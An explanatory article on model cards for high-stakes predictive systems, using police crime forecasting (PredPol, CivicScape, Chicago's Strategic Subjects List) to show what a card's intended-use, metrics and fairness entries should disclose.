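# Model cards for high-stakes predictive systems, with a police forecasting model as the example

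## What a model card is and what its authors wanted it to do

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a trained machine learning model. The developer uses it to state what the model is for, what data went into it, how well it performs for different groups of people and what harm it may do. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a preprint released in October 2018, and presented it at a conference on fairness and accountability in Atlanta in January 2019. Eight of the nine co-authors worked at Google. By late 2025 the paper had more than 2,000 citations, according to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025), and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, had adopted the format.

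Any trained model can have a card, but the proposal grew out of concern about high-stakes predictive systems. Such a system consists of a model and the people and procedures around it, and its predictions inform decisions that can seriously affect someone's liberty, health, income or safety. Mitchell and colleagues had health care, employment, education and law enforcement in mind. One example is a model that police use to forecast where crime will be recorded next.

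### Training, evaluation and thresholds

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. To train one, a developer supplies many past cases with known outcomes, and a program adjusts the parameters until the function's outputs come close to those outcomes. For a crime forecast, one case might be a small area of the map during one hour (a cell-hour), and the outcome would be whether police records show a crime there. Nobody writes the finished rule by hand, so even the developer cannot tell how the model will behave without testing it.

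To evaluate a model, the developer runs it on cases held back from training and compares its predictions with what happened. The cases are held back because a model can reproduce its training cases almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones. The choice of test cases matters just as much. A face detector that does well on photographs of young people may fail on old people, and a test set with few old faces will not reveal it. A single average over all the test cases will not reveal it either if the group that the model fails is small.

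Many models produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which to act on it. In the police case, the system flags a cell-hour for attention when its score is above the threshold. If the force lowers the threshold, the system catches more of the hours in which a crime is recorded but also raises more false alarms. Raising it has the opposite effect. Choosing the right level requires a judgement about which error is worse, and people will judge that differently depending on their position relative to the system. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of surveillance, where those who run a system may care most about what it misses, while those being watched may care most about false alarms. They advise developers to report every type of error and to explain which ones they tried hardest to reduce, and why.

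### Errors that came to light too late

In 2018 the makers of machine learning models had no standard way of reporting any of this. Researchers had found systematic errors in commercial face detection, criminal justice tools and software that rates comments for abuse, but only after the models were in use and the people affected had complained. Mitchell and colleagues describe how Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face. She and her collaborators then measured the problem and found that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. An organisation thinking of buying one of these products could not have learned this from any documentation supplied with it.

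Older industries had also tested products without accounting for everyone who would use them. Car makers ran crash tests without dummies of typical female build until researchers discovered that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. Drug companies ran trials only on men, and women then received overdoses. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration required companies to break down trial results by age, race and gender.

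"Model Cards for Model Reporting" calls for results on combinations of groups, such as Black women, as well as on each group separately. The reason comes from a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women in hiring. The judges reasoned that the company could not be doing so because it hired many women, as secretaries, and many Black people, for the factory. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men. A developer who reports results only for women and for Black people separately can miss poor results for Black women in the same way.

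### The nine parts of the template

The card should fit on one or two pages. Mitchell and colleagues divide it as follows:

1. Model details: who developed the model and when, what type of model it is, how this version differs from earlier ones, and where to send questions.
2. Intended use: the tasks and users the developer had in mind, and the uses that are out of scope.
3. Factors: the groups of people, the instruments (a type of camera, say) and the surroundings across which performance may vary.
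4. Metrics: the performance measures, the reason for choosing them, any threshold, and how the developer estimated the uncertainty.
5. Evaluation data: the datasets for the tests, why the developer chose them, and how the developer prepared them.
6. Training data: the same information about the data behind the model, as far as the developer can give it.
7. Quantitative analyses: the results themselves, for each factor alone and for combinations.
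8. Ethical considerations: sensitive data, possible harms and who would suffer them, and what the developer did to reduce the risk.
9. Caveats and recommendations: anything left over, such as groups missing from the test data or further tests that somebody ought to run.

Some of these entries are stricter than they look. The one on out-of-scope uses is inspired by warning labels on food and toys, and the developer is supposed to anticipate related uses that a customer might try and warn against them. One sample warning reads "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of one). Under "factors", the developer lists what could plausibly affect performance, then what the tests covered, and explains any difference between the two lists. For example, a developer may know that skin type affects face detection but have no test photographs labelled by skin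 type, and the card should then disclose that gap.

The entry on evaluation data contains a similar demand. If a company builds a model for a workplace where the staff are much alike, Mitchell and colleagues suggest two test sets, one that matches the staff and another with people who are likely to be harder for the model, such as children or the elderly. They would also like the test data to be public so that outsiders can repeat the tests.

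Readers can use the quantitative part to check whether the model is fair under some formal definitions. If the model misses true cases at the same rate in every group, it satisfies equality of opportunity. If its false alarm rate is also the same in every group, it satisfies a stronger criterion, equality of odds. The developer should give confidence intervals with these figures to show how far chance could have moved them. The intervals matter more as groups get smaller, and combining two or three characteristics shrinks groups quickly.

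### A smile detector and a toxicity classifier

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two example cards, neither for a model that makes high-stakes decisions. The first is for a model that detects smiles in photographs, trained and tested on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity pictures. Its intended uses include finding happy moments in a photo album and describing pictures to blind people. The card rules out using the model to read emotions from faces, because the people who labelled the pictures judged only whether each face appeared to be smiling.

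Mitchell and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5 and report four error rates: the share of unsmiling faces that the model labels as smiling, the share of smiling faces that it misses, the share of "smiling" labels that are wrong, and the share of "not smiling" labels that are wrong. Overall, all four lie between 0.04 and 0.14, but they vary by age and gender. The model's "smiling" labels are wrong much more often for older men than for any other group, and it misses men's smiles more often than women's. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the model may suit an application where finding smiles matters more than establishing their absence, and that it may not suit a diverse public. They also note that the dataset has no labels for race or skin type and divides people into male and female only.

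The second card describes the toxicity classifier of Perspective API, a service from Google's sister company Jigsaw that scores how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. The developers intend it to support human moderators, and they rule out using it for fully automatic moderation or to judge individuals.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" tests Perspective's toxicity classifier on artificial sentences that differ only in the identity term. Real comments that mention certain groups contain a disproportionate amount of abuse, so testing on them would mix up the model's errors with the commenters' behaviour. For each term, the paper reports how well the scores separate toxic sentences from harmless ones, regardless of the threshold. Version 1 did badly on several terms, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". After the Perspective team worked on the problem, version 5 performed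 much more evenly across terms.

Two versions of the same product therefore gave quite different results for the same sentence. A card for version 5 would mislead anyone still running version 1, so the co-authors conclude that every release needs an updated card. They also suggest that routine cards might help teams find such faults earlier. That is plausible, but the example is weak evidence for it, because users had already noticed the fault in version 1 and the team had repaired it by the time the card was written.

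### Who should read the card, and what should follow

Mitchell and colleagues list seven kinds of reader. Machine learning practitioners would use the card to judge how well a model suits a task and to track its performance over time. Developers of other models would compare results, and software developers would design products around the known errors. Policymakers would see how a system can fail people. Organisations would decide whether to adopt the model. Readers with some knowledge of machine learning would learn how they might adapt or restrict it. The people the model affects might understand it better or "use information in the card to pursue remedies".

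The main hope is that model cards will make developers compete on the quality of their models. If developers publish comparable cards, a customer can compare two models on the errors that matter locally and choose the better one or neither. Developers whose models do well then have a reason to publish, and the rest have a reason to improve. A card can also help even if no one reads it, because a developer who must report results by group first has to measure them, and may find a fault before release.

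For a police force, the first route can fail at several points. Someone at the force has to see the card before the force signs the contract, and has to understand the error rates. The test results have to hold for that city, and the force has to be free to reject the model. The residents of a flagged neighbourhood do not choose the model, so the card helps them only if it gives them grounds for a complaint that someone will hear. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that cards may serve practitioners and regulators better than the people affected. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 cards, found that they had a moderate effect on how often people download a model, but it did not measure decisions to deploy one. The 2019 paper does not test how readers respond to cards and leaves that to future work.

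### The limits its authors stated

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever writes it. They thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading results, deliberate or accidental. The developer chooses the test data, the groups and the threshold, and can choose ones that hide the model's flaws.

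Another limit is secrecy, which the template openly allows. Developers need not reveal proprietary training techniques, and where the training data are confidential, they need only give basic facts about how the data are distributed across groups. The co-authors' own toxicity card describes its training data as proprietary and names online forums "such as" Wikipedia and the *New York Times* as sources. This secrecy hardly matters for a smile detector, but it is a serious concession for a model built on police records, because those records determine what the model can predict. Developers also leave entries out. In a sample of 100 cards from Hugging Face, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that only about 60% listed out-of-scope uses.

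The third condition is that the card is supposed to accompany a model after a careful review has found that the foreseeable benefits outweigh the foreseeable risks. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" does not say who should carry out this review or by what standard. But the condition means that having a card is not enough to justify deploying a model, since a developer can write a complete and truthful card for a model that nobody should use.

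### Datasheets, audits and system cards

A datasheet documents a dataset, much as a model card documents a model. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the name from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. A datasheet is longer than a model card. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) counts over fifty questions in it, including why the dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected and cleaned, and who maintains it. A crime forecasting model's card might give the years and types of crime in the training data, and the datasheet would explain how an incident came to be in the police records.

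A model's developer writes its card, whereas an outsider carries out a third-party audit and can look for things the developer failed to test or preferred not to report. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such audits alongside cards, as well as attempts by experts and lay people to make the model fail. An auditor can use a card as a list of claims to check.

AI laboratories now also publish system cards for their general-purpose models, and these are far longer than the two-page format. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one large language model, came out on September 1 and has a table of contents that runs to page 210. It covers tests in seven areas, including hacking ability, resistance to misuse and the possible welfare of the model. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house, and outside evaluators ran some. The account of the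 training data takes up less than a page and describes a proprietary mix of public web content, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Despite the name, most system cards concentrate on the model and omit the access controls, logging and other machinery around it, an omission that *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) criticizes. Much of their length is due to general-purpose models having no single task, which means the developer has to test for many uses and abuses. A crime forecaster has one task and one kind of customer, so its developer can answer the questions of the 2019 template quite precisely.

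## How a police forecasting model works

Police forecasting software makes two kinds of predictions. A place-based forecast estimates where and when police are likely to record a crime. A person-based forecast estimates which individuals are likely to commit a crime or suffer one. Chicago's police had a person-based tool, the Strategic Subjects List, which *Can Open-Source Fix Predictive Policing?* (Ciston, Mann and colleagues, 2025) describes as automated profiling. In September 2026, a post on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relayed a newer case from the news site 404 Media, in which US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who then pull over drivers they do not suspect of any specific crime.

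The example model makes place-based forecasts by scoring squares on a map, and it needs no information about named people. But officers act on the forecast by watching, questioning and sometimes searching whoever is there. At a National Academies workshop, the law professor Andrew Ferguson described the worry that police would use a forecast of high crime to justify more stops, at the expense of residents' protection against unreasonable searches (*Place-Based Predictive Policing*, 2025).

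A model can forecast where crime is likely because crime clusters. Some places have a lot of crime for years because of what is there, such as a late-night petrol station where people gather and get into fights. Some crimes also follow closely on others. Burglars often return to the same area and a shooting can provoke a retaliation, typically within a few hundred metres, according to *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (2017). Jerry Ratcliffe of Temple University told the National Academies workshop that in the two weeks after a shooting in Philadelphia, another within 400 feet was 33% more likely than expected.

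### From a crime report to a patrol

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe a working system in unusual detail. They ran it with three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013 and tested its forecasts in Kent, England. In Los Angeles it worked like this:

1. A victim reports a burglary, or an officer comes across one, and the police enter it in their records system.
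2. Once an hour, software on the police server sends the date, time, address and type of each new crime to the forecasting servers, which convert the address to map coordinates.
3. The coordinates place the crime in one square of a grid. Each square is 150 metres on a side.
4. At four in the morning a program re-estimates the model from the previous 365 days of records and scores every square for the coming shifts.
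5. The program ranks the squares and marks the top 20 in each division on a map.
6. Commanders print the map and hand it out at roll call, and officers visit the marked squares when they have time.
7. Whatever crimes the police record there go into the records system, and the next morning's forecast draws on them.

A developer could have made several of these choices differently, and a card should disclose them. Mohler and colleagues chose 150 metres because it was the size of a city block in one Los Angeles division, then used it everywhere, including rural Kent. They call the choice of 365 days subjective. Taking the top 20 squares also sets a score threshold that changes from day to day. On a quiet day, the program will flag the twentieth square even if its score is low.

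Commanders told officers to "get in the box" and let them decide what to do there. Mohler and colleagues measured how long officers spent in the squares but decided that it was not feasible to collect detailed logs of what they did. Their study therefore cannot show whether officers in a flagged square had friendly chats with residents or searched them.

The last step closes a feedback loop. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) separates the incidents that residents report from those that officers discover on patrol. Residents can report a crime from anywhere in the city, but officers discover crimes only where they go, which the forecast influences. The model does not distinguish between the two kinds of record, so it predicts where someone will report or discover an incident, which can differ from where crime happens.

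### An example city

In a hypothetical city whose map is divided into 2,000 cells, each day has 2,000 × 24 = 48,000 cell-hours. On a typical day, 48 of those cell-hours have a recorded crime. The base rate is therefore one in a thousand, and an average cell has a recorded crime about once every 42 days.

Real base rates can be lower. The Southwest division of the Los Angeles police covers 34 square kilometres, or about 1,500 of the cells that Mohler and colleagues used. During part of their study it recorded about eight burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars a day, or roughly one crime per 4,000 cell-hours. A model that covers more types of crime or uses bigger cells will have a higher base rate.

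### PredPol's aftershock model

The system in Los Angeles used a self-exciting model, in which each event temporarily raises the expected rate of further events. Seismologists developed such models for earthquakes and their aftershocks. Ensign and colleagues identify this one as the model behind PredPol, a commercial product that the Los Angeles police and other US forces used. It gives each cell an expected number of crimes per day:

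rate = m + sum of k · w · exp(−w · days since the event)

The sum runs over all past crimes in that cell. The background rate, m, differs from cell to cell and represents whatever makes a place chronically prone to crime. The other two values, k and w, are the same in every cell. Each crime directly triggers an average of k further crimes, and w determines how fast its influence fades.

A cell with m = 0.02 a day, k = 0.2 and w = 0.1 has a rate of 0.02 if it has no past crimes. A burglary yesterday adds 0.2 × 0.1 × exp(−0.1), or about 0.018, raising the rate to about 0.038. The addition halves roughly every seven days, so the rate is down to 0.030 a week after the burglary and 0.021 after 30 days. Over the long run the cell would average 0.02 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.025 crimes a day, which is fairly ordinary for the example city.

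So one burglary nearly doubles the rate, but a cell with a background rate of 0.05 and no recent crime still ranks higher. The background rate can therefore determine most of the list, and it seems to have done so in Los Angeles. In the Southwest division, 97% of the squares flagged on one day were on the next day's list, and 62% were there 30 days later. Human crime analysts, who chose their own 20 squares for comparison, repeated only 27% from one day to the next. Most people in a flagged square would get extra police attention for weeks, even if the forecasts are "dynamic", as Mohler and colleagues call them.

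A program estimates m, k and w from the records, starting with a guess. It first calculates the probability that each past crime belongs to the background and the probability that it is an aftershock of each earlier crime in the same cell. Suppose the cell in the example above has a second burglary today, when its rate is 0.038. The background contributes 0.020 of that rate and yesterday's burglary contributes 0.018, so the program counts the new burglary as 52% background and 48% aftershock. It then uses these fractions to update the three values. For example, k becomes the share of all crimes that count as aftershocks. The program repeats both steps until the values settle.

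The formula's only input is the time and place of recorded crimes. It uses no data on residents' race or income, and Ensign and colleagues note that it uses no other context either. Mohler and colleagues write that officers may end a chain of aftershocks by intervening, and that the model does not account for this. If patrols suppress burglary in a flagged cell, fewer burglaries will be recorded there, and the program cannot distinguish that cell from one where burglars lost interest.

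Another limit is that a crime raises the rate only in its own cell. If a house across the street from a burglary lies in the next cell, the burglary does not change its score. *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* describes a version in which the effect spreads to nearby places, fading with distance, and other "leading indicators" feed into the background rate. A buyer could not tell which version was on offer from a card that named only "a self-exciting model".

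### CivicScape's neural networks

CivicScape took a different approach to both forecasting and disclosure. Its founder, Brett Goldstein, had run a crime prediction unit as a commander in the Chicago police. The company put its code online in March 2017 (Defense One, 2017). At the time, it had six pilot projects in cities, according to Government Technology's *Predictive Policing Startup Publishes Code Online, Seeks to Address Bias*.

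A copy of the README that introduces CivicScape's code is still on the code-sharing site GitHub. It describes the model as an ensemble of neural networks, which are models made of many layered, adjustable calculations. Each network gives every area of about three blocks' radius a score for each hour. The final score is an average that gives more weight to networks that have done well recently. The inputs are records of violent and property crime, the time and census tract of each event, the weather, and residents' calls to the city about problems such as broken street lights and abandoned buildings.

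Recorded crime is so rare that a network trained on every cell-hour could score well by never predicting a crime. According to Ciston and colleagues, CivicScape therefore used downsampling, discarding crime-free cell-hours before training until half of those left contained a crime. In the example city, this would mean keeping 48 of each day's 47,952 crime-free cell-hours.

Downsampling makes the scores far too high as probabilities unless the developer corrects for it. In the example city, a score of 0.5 from an otherwise accurate network would correspond to a real chance of about 0.1%, and a score of 0.9 to about 0.9%. The ranking of cells would not change, but a commander who read 0.9 as a 90% chance would overestimate the risk by a factor of about a hundred. In its README, CivicScape promises the absolute chance of crime as well as the relative one, but mentions no correction.

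### What CivicScape disclosed

Alongside the code and the README, CivicScape published four notebooks, which are documents that combine text with runnable code. They covered the input data audit, model performance, police deployment and bias. The company released all this about a year and a half before Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, so it had no template to follow. The table compares the release with the nine parts of their model card.

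| Part of a model card | In the README and notebooks | Not in the README |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Type of model, how the networks combine, where to send feedback | The version adapted for each city |
| Intended use | Helping police decide where to send officers | Any out-of-scope use |
| Factors | Race, income and police practice as sources of bias in the records | The areas or groups for which accuracy may vary |
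| Metrics | Definitions of the true and false positive and negative rates | The threshold, and any measure of uncertainty |
| Evaluation data | Recent recorded crimes, by hour and three-block area | The cities and dates of the tests |
| Training data | Types of input, their sources, and a notebook for finding gaps | Data that police clients would not release |
| Quantitative analyses | A notebook for calculating the metrics and comparing them with a baseline | The results |
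| Ethical considerations | A notebook on bias and the company's attempts to reduce it | Which residents might suffer harm, and how |
| Caveats and recommendations | An invitation to criticise the model | Further tests that somebody ought to run |

CivicScape was most candid about bias, which it discussed more specifically than many later model cards do. Its notebook on the subject, which Ciston and colleagues quote at length, cites evidence that police arrest Black Americans for marijuana possession far more often than white Americans, although both use the drug at about the same rate. CivicScape therefore left minor drug offences out of its data. The model did not use anyone's race, but the company acknowledged that the location of a crime can indirectly indicate race and income.

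Results and limits of use are the weak points, and the published code did not make up for them. William Isaac, a researcher who had studied bias in predictive policing, examined the code and found that CivicScape had posted a generic version, although it adapted the system for each client. His criticism appeared in a Bloomberg profile of the company, which the college magazine CC Magazine reprinted as *The AI Police* (2017). In the same article, Goldstein conceded that police clients would not let him share some of the data. Yet CivicScape board chair Anne Milgram and a former Philadelphia police commissioner had written in The Hill's *Technology can lead the way in better policing*, "We post everything there is to know about our tool". Their article did not name the tool, but CivicScape posted the article on its blog in July 2017, according to a public records request on MuckRock's *FOIA*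 (2018).

When Ciston and colleagues tried the notebooks years later, they could open them after some repairs but could not run the code, because CivicScape had supplied no data with it. They read the code instead, and their account shows how hard it is to learn what a model does that way. They criticise the company for using complaints about street trees in Philadelphia as a sign that a neighbourhood needs policing. But in the lines they quote, the program marks the tree complaints and then leaves them out of its totals, so they may never have reached the model. They also describe CivicScape as an aftershock model like PredPol's, while the README mentions only neural networks. A model card normally lists the inputs and states the type of model, which would have settled both points without anyone reading the code.

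### Who used it, and what became of it

By mid-2017, nine cities were using or installing CivicScape, according to CC Magazine. Annual fees ranged from $30,000 for cities with fewer than 100,000 people to $155,000 for cities with more than a million. Camden and Linden, in New Jersey, were the furthest along. Ciston and colleagues also name Chicago and Philadelphia. The published code has a folder for Philadelphia, but the city's complaint records are public, so the folder does not prove that the police there used CivicScape.

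In Camden, the forecast went to a control room, where the map changed every hour. Analysts brought up feeds from surveillance cameras covering the flagged blocks, and staff passed instructions to officers on the street. Those officers did not know whether an order came from the software, a superior's judgement or both, which an official told Bloomberg was deliberate. A Los Angeles officer with a printed map knew which squares to visit, but not whether the model or an analyst had chosen them. Even a perfect model card would not have helped Camden officers allow for the model's known errors, because they did not know when the model was involved.

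The buyers do not seem to have pressed the company on fairness. Goldstein visited both New Jersey departments with the Bloomberg reporter, and neither department raised it. Linden's doubts were about software vendors' extravagant claims. Camden's chief had heard no criticism about transparency. Ezekiel Edwards of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which CivicScape had consulted, welcomed the published code but told Government Technology that he was not convinced the tool would be any fairer than earlier ones.

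CivicScape then disappeared from public view, and it is unclear whether the company formally closed. Ciston and colleagues, relying on a 2021 article, write that Camden still uses its software, but the Atlas of Surveillance's *Camden County Police Department*, an entry in a database of police technology, lists CivicScape as a previous supplier. The department now has forecasting software from ShotSpotter, a company best known for gunshot detectors and since renamed SoundThinking. Govlaunch's *Camden County, NJ Police Department test artificial intelligence to predict crime* reports that civilian analysts were choosing where to send patrols when Camden first tried the ShotSpotter software. This suggests that the force had already stopped relying on CivicScape.

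### How far police use such tools now

Several American cities have given up place-based forecasting or banned it. Santa Cruz began a pilot in 2011, suspended the practice in 2017 and outlawed it in 2020, and Oakland banned it in January 2021, according to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers. Ferguson told the 2024 National Academies workshop that many of the early programmes had ended or changed. He added that police still used data to predict crime, and that predictive analytics were now a common part of everyday police systems.

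British police have tested and used AI to predict crime hotspots, among other things, according to SPRITE+ Hub's *Policing and AI*. In *Demand Limits on Police AI*, the civil liberties group Liberty objects that British forces also make forecasts about individuals, both offenders and victims.

It is hard to establish how many police forces use such tools. In 2017, Edwards had no firm number for how many of the roughly 18,000 US police departments did, and the products have since changed owners and names. PredPol, which had sent predictions to dozens of US agencies, became Geolitica in 2021, The Markup reported. SoundThinking later hired Geolitica's engineers and acquired its patents. It now sells forecasting as "resource management", according to a WIRED article reposted in TGN's Newsletter. SoundThinking's own product descends from HunchLab, whose original developer wrote in Element 84's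 *Why We Sold HunchLab* that the word "predictive" was never very accurate.

Others have moved away from the term "predictive policing" too. Northwestern University's *Ethical Framework Aims to Reduce Bias in Data Driven Policing* (2023) summarises a framework by the philosophers Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins for evaluating the practice, which they call "place-based algorithmic patrol management". The Atlas of Surveillance used to list Camden's entry under "Predictive Policing" and now lists it under "Software-Directed Policing". There is less evidence about what police forces call it, but a resident who searches a city's contracts for "predictive policing" may find nothing even if officers receive a forecast at every shift.

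## Intended use: what the model is for, who may use it and what it must not be used for

The intended-use entry of the model card should state what officers may do with a forecast, since a product name like "resource management" doesn't specify this. Mitchell and colleagues let developers define the intended uses as broadly or narrowly as they like. In one of their examples, a plant recognition model could cover plants worldwide or only those of the Pacific Northwest. That freedom does little harm with plants, but it would also let the developer of a police forecasting model write "supports patrol planning" and consider the entry complete.

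### What the entry has to settle

For a high-stakes predictive system, the entry should fix six things:

- The quantity predicted. The example model estimates the chance that police will record a crime in a cell-hour. If the card calls this "crime risk", readers will forget that many crimes never reach the records.
- The decision it informs. A commander choosing where to send tonight's patrols needs a different forecast from a chief deciding how many officers each district should have next year.
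- The permitted user. A crime analyst may know what a score of 0.9 means, while an officer with a printed map may not. The US Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024) advises forces to withhold such systems from staff whose training is out of date.
- The permitted action, meaning what officers may do when they arrive.
- The place and period of the tests. Good results on one city's records from one year are weak evidence about another city, or about the same city five years later.
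- The uses ruled out. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to name any technology that customers could confuse with the model. For a place-based forecast, that is a person-based one.

Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* also asks developers to list foreseeable misuse, and suggests bringing in someone who studies technology and society, such as a lawyer or sociologist. It describes misuse as using a model "in a way it will not work for", but also asks what users ought not to do. Police work needs this broader question, because a forecast can be right about where burglars will strike and still lead to unlawful searches.

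### Four ways to support a patrol

Under "supports patrol planning", a commander could send officers to a flagged cell to do any of the following:

1. Park a marked car on the corner for a quarter of an hour, where everyone can see it.
2. Walk around and ask shopkeepers and residents what has been going on.
3. Watch the street from an unmarked car and note who comes and goes.
4. Stop people, question them and search some of them.

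Most alarms will be false, and the harm a false alarm does depends greatly on which of these actions follows it. If a flagged cell-hour in the example city has ten times the base rate, or a 1% chance of a recorded crime, 99 out of 100 flagged cell-hours will have no recorded crime. A false alarm that sends the marked car wastes fifteen minutes of police time, while one that leads to stops harms innocent people. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) makes the same point about risk scores for people, noting that false positives matter less when the response is benign and inexpensive but can become "a huge problem" when it is invasive.

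The developer cannot justify a threshold without knowing what police will do when a score exceeds it, because a score high enough for parking a patrol car may be far too low for any other action. The Department of Justice says the choice of response may matter more than the choice of model, and cites research in which a simple spreadsheet model forecast about as well as commercial products.

In the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, calls the step from forecast to action the "handoff problem". Her example is an officer who has seen many forecasts for one part of town and starts to concentrate on it even without a current forecast. No developer intended that use, and it will not show up in the software.

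People sometimes act on a system's output while knowing almost nothing about it. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes an Oregon court case in which an immigration officer testified that a lead from a mapping tool had prompted a raid. The officer did not know what evidence the tool's recommendations were based on. The tool locates people whom the government may deport and does not forecast crime, but police forecasts are also passed to officers to act on.

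"Patrol planning" is also too narrow, since it leaves out responses that need no patrol. In Newark, New Jersey, a university project used a forecasting method to map where gun violence was concentrated, and residents asked why so much of it occurred around corner shops. They interviewed owners and customers, and the project then installed street lighting. Nancy La Vigne told the National Academies workshop that some violent crimes decreased afterwards. Her brief account does not establish that the lights caused the decrease, but it describes a use that a developer might want to permit.

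### From suspecting a place to suspecting a person

Suppose a flagged cell-hour has a 1% chance of a recorded crime and 100 people are in the cell during that hour. If any crime would be committed by just one of those people, the chance that a given person is the offender is 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 100,000 in an average cell with the same number of people. The forecast changes the odds slightly, but it changes them equally for the burglar, the postman and the woman whose home was burgled last week, causing the model to flag the cell. It therefore gives an officer no reason to suspect one of them rather than another.

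American law draws a similar line, though less firmly. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and police may briefly stop someone to investigate only if they have a reasonable suspicion of criminal activity, a lower standard than the one for an arrest. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the US Supreme Court considered how much a location can contribute to that suspicion. Four police cars had driven into a part of Chicago known for drug dealing, and a man named Wardlow looked at the officers and ran. They caught him and found a handgun. The court ruled that being in "an area of expected criminal activity" is not enough to justify a stop, but that officers may take the location into account. Five of the nine justices found that the location and the running together were enough.

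Lawyers worry that a forecast could help justify a police stop. An officer may not stop a man merely for standing in a flagged cell, but may be able to stop him for standing there and behaving evasively, even if the same behaviour elsewhere would not justify a stop. The forecast would then have both sent the officer to look for something suspicious and supplied part of the justification for the stop. Joh expects courts to accept forecasts as a factor in reasonable suspicion, as they already accept informants and tips, and doubts that the Fourth Amendment will do much to restrain their use.

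Judges have already cited research on places in cases about individuals. The D.C. Circuit (2023) upheld the stop and search of Theodore Douglas by two votes to one, and Judge Randolph opened a separate opinion supporting that result with a quotation about the concentration of crime in "hot spots".

A model card can state that police may use a forecast to decide where to send officers, but not as any part of the reason for stopping someone there. This rule is stricter than what the courts have said, but it follows a distinction Chief Judge Gregory drew in the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Curry* (2020). Police in Richmond, Virginia, had heard gunshots near a housing development and stopped several men walking in a field, including Billy Curry, without a reason to suspect any of them in particular. The court ruled against the police by nine votes to six. The ABA Journal's *4th Circuit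 spars over predictive policing* reports that Judge Wilkinson complained in dissent that the majority had "delivered a gut-punch to predictive policing". Gregory disagreed, writing that police could still send officers to places where they expected crime, but that how those officers treated people on arrival was a separate question. The court did not have to decide what a forecast could justify, because gunfire had prompted the stop.

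### Chicago's Strategic Subjects List

The Strategic Subjects List started as an attempt to identify people who were likely to be killed. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built it for the Chicago police with federal money. For each person with an arrest record, the first version counted how many people arrested with them had later become homicide victims. It also counted victims who had been arrested with one of those fellow arrestees. Both counts used links from the previous five years and gave recent ones more weight.

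On March 26, 2013, the department put 426 people on the list, after its operations centre had reviewed the scores and changed some of the names. The department regarded them as "persons of interest", although they were potential victims. District commanders were to decide what to do about them without specific guidance.

Saunders and her colleagues at the research institute RAND evaluated this pilot. They interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts and observed 48 presentations at the department's management meetings. In about two-thirds of the presentations, nobody mentioned the list. When senior officers did give advice, it included finding ways to detain listed people for longer. One district sent the commander or a deputy and someone from a non-profit organisation to warn people on the list that they were in danger. Most districts probably only told officers to contact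 listed people, either at home or when they happened to notice them.

Saunders and colleagues compared the 426 people on the list with similar people who were not on it, using statistical weights to match the groups on age, arrests, links to homicide victims and other characteristics. Over the following year, people on the list were 39% more likely to have a recorded interaction with the police, but no less likely to be shot or killed. Homicides in the city fell after the list was introduced, but they had already been falling for months, and the researchers found similar drops when they used false starting dates.

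The only significant difference in gun violence was that people on the list were 2.88 times as likely as the matched group to be arrested for a shooting. This figure is uncertain because it is based on nine arrests among people on the list and five in the matched group. The records also lack the date of the shooting for four of the nine, so some of those shootings may have happened before the list existed. But the department's own explanation was that officers looked through the list for possible suspects after a shooting. That explanation is evidence of drift even if the figure is wrong. The list was also a poor guide to suspects or victims. Of the city's 405 homicide victims that year, three were among the 426 people on the list.

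Later versions predicted whether someone would be a victim or an offender in a shooting within 18 months, and combined both predictions in one score. By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The researchers scored everyone the police had arrested in the four years before the calculation, whether or not the arrest involved violence. Someone who had been shot but never arrested had no score, because the department had no identification number for victims.

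The score's uses also multiplied. The department used it to help choose people to visit with offers of social services, and several senior officers told the Inspector General that this was its only purpose. But the department's orders also covered its use in a gang strategy and in a programme of tougher prosecution for repeat offenders, for which district commanders may have used the score as one of ten criteria. From March 2015, officers referred to scores in arrest reports. The visits themselves carried a threat, since anyone who received one could face harsher charges if arrested later.

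Every sworn officer could look up the scores, and nobody monitored who did so or why. The county sheriff had been entitled to the scores under an agreement since 2015, and prosecutors sometimes received them with defendants' records, although department staff told the Inspector General that no outside agency had access. Emails to the mayor's office about shootings sometimes mentioned whether a victim or offender had a score. Staff at the outside agencies said they had received no guidelines on using the scores.

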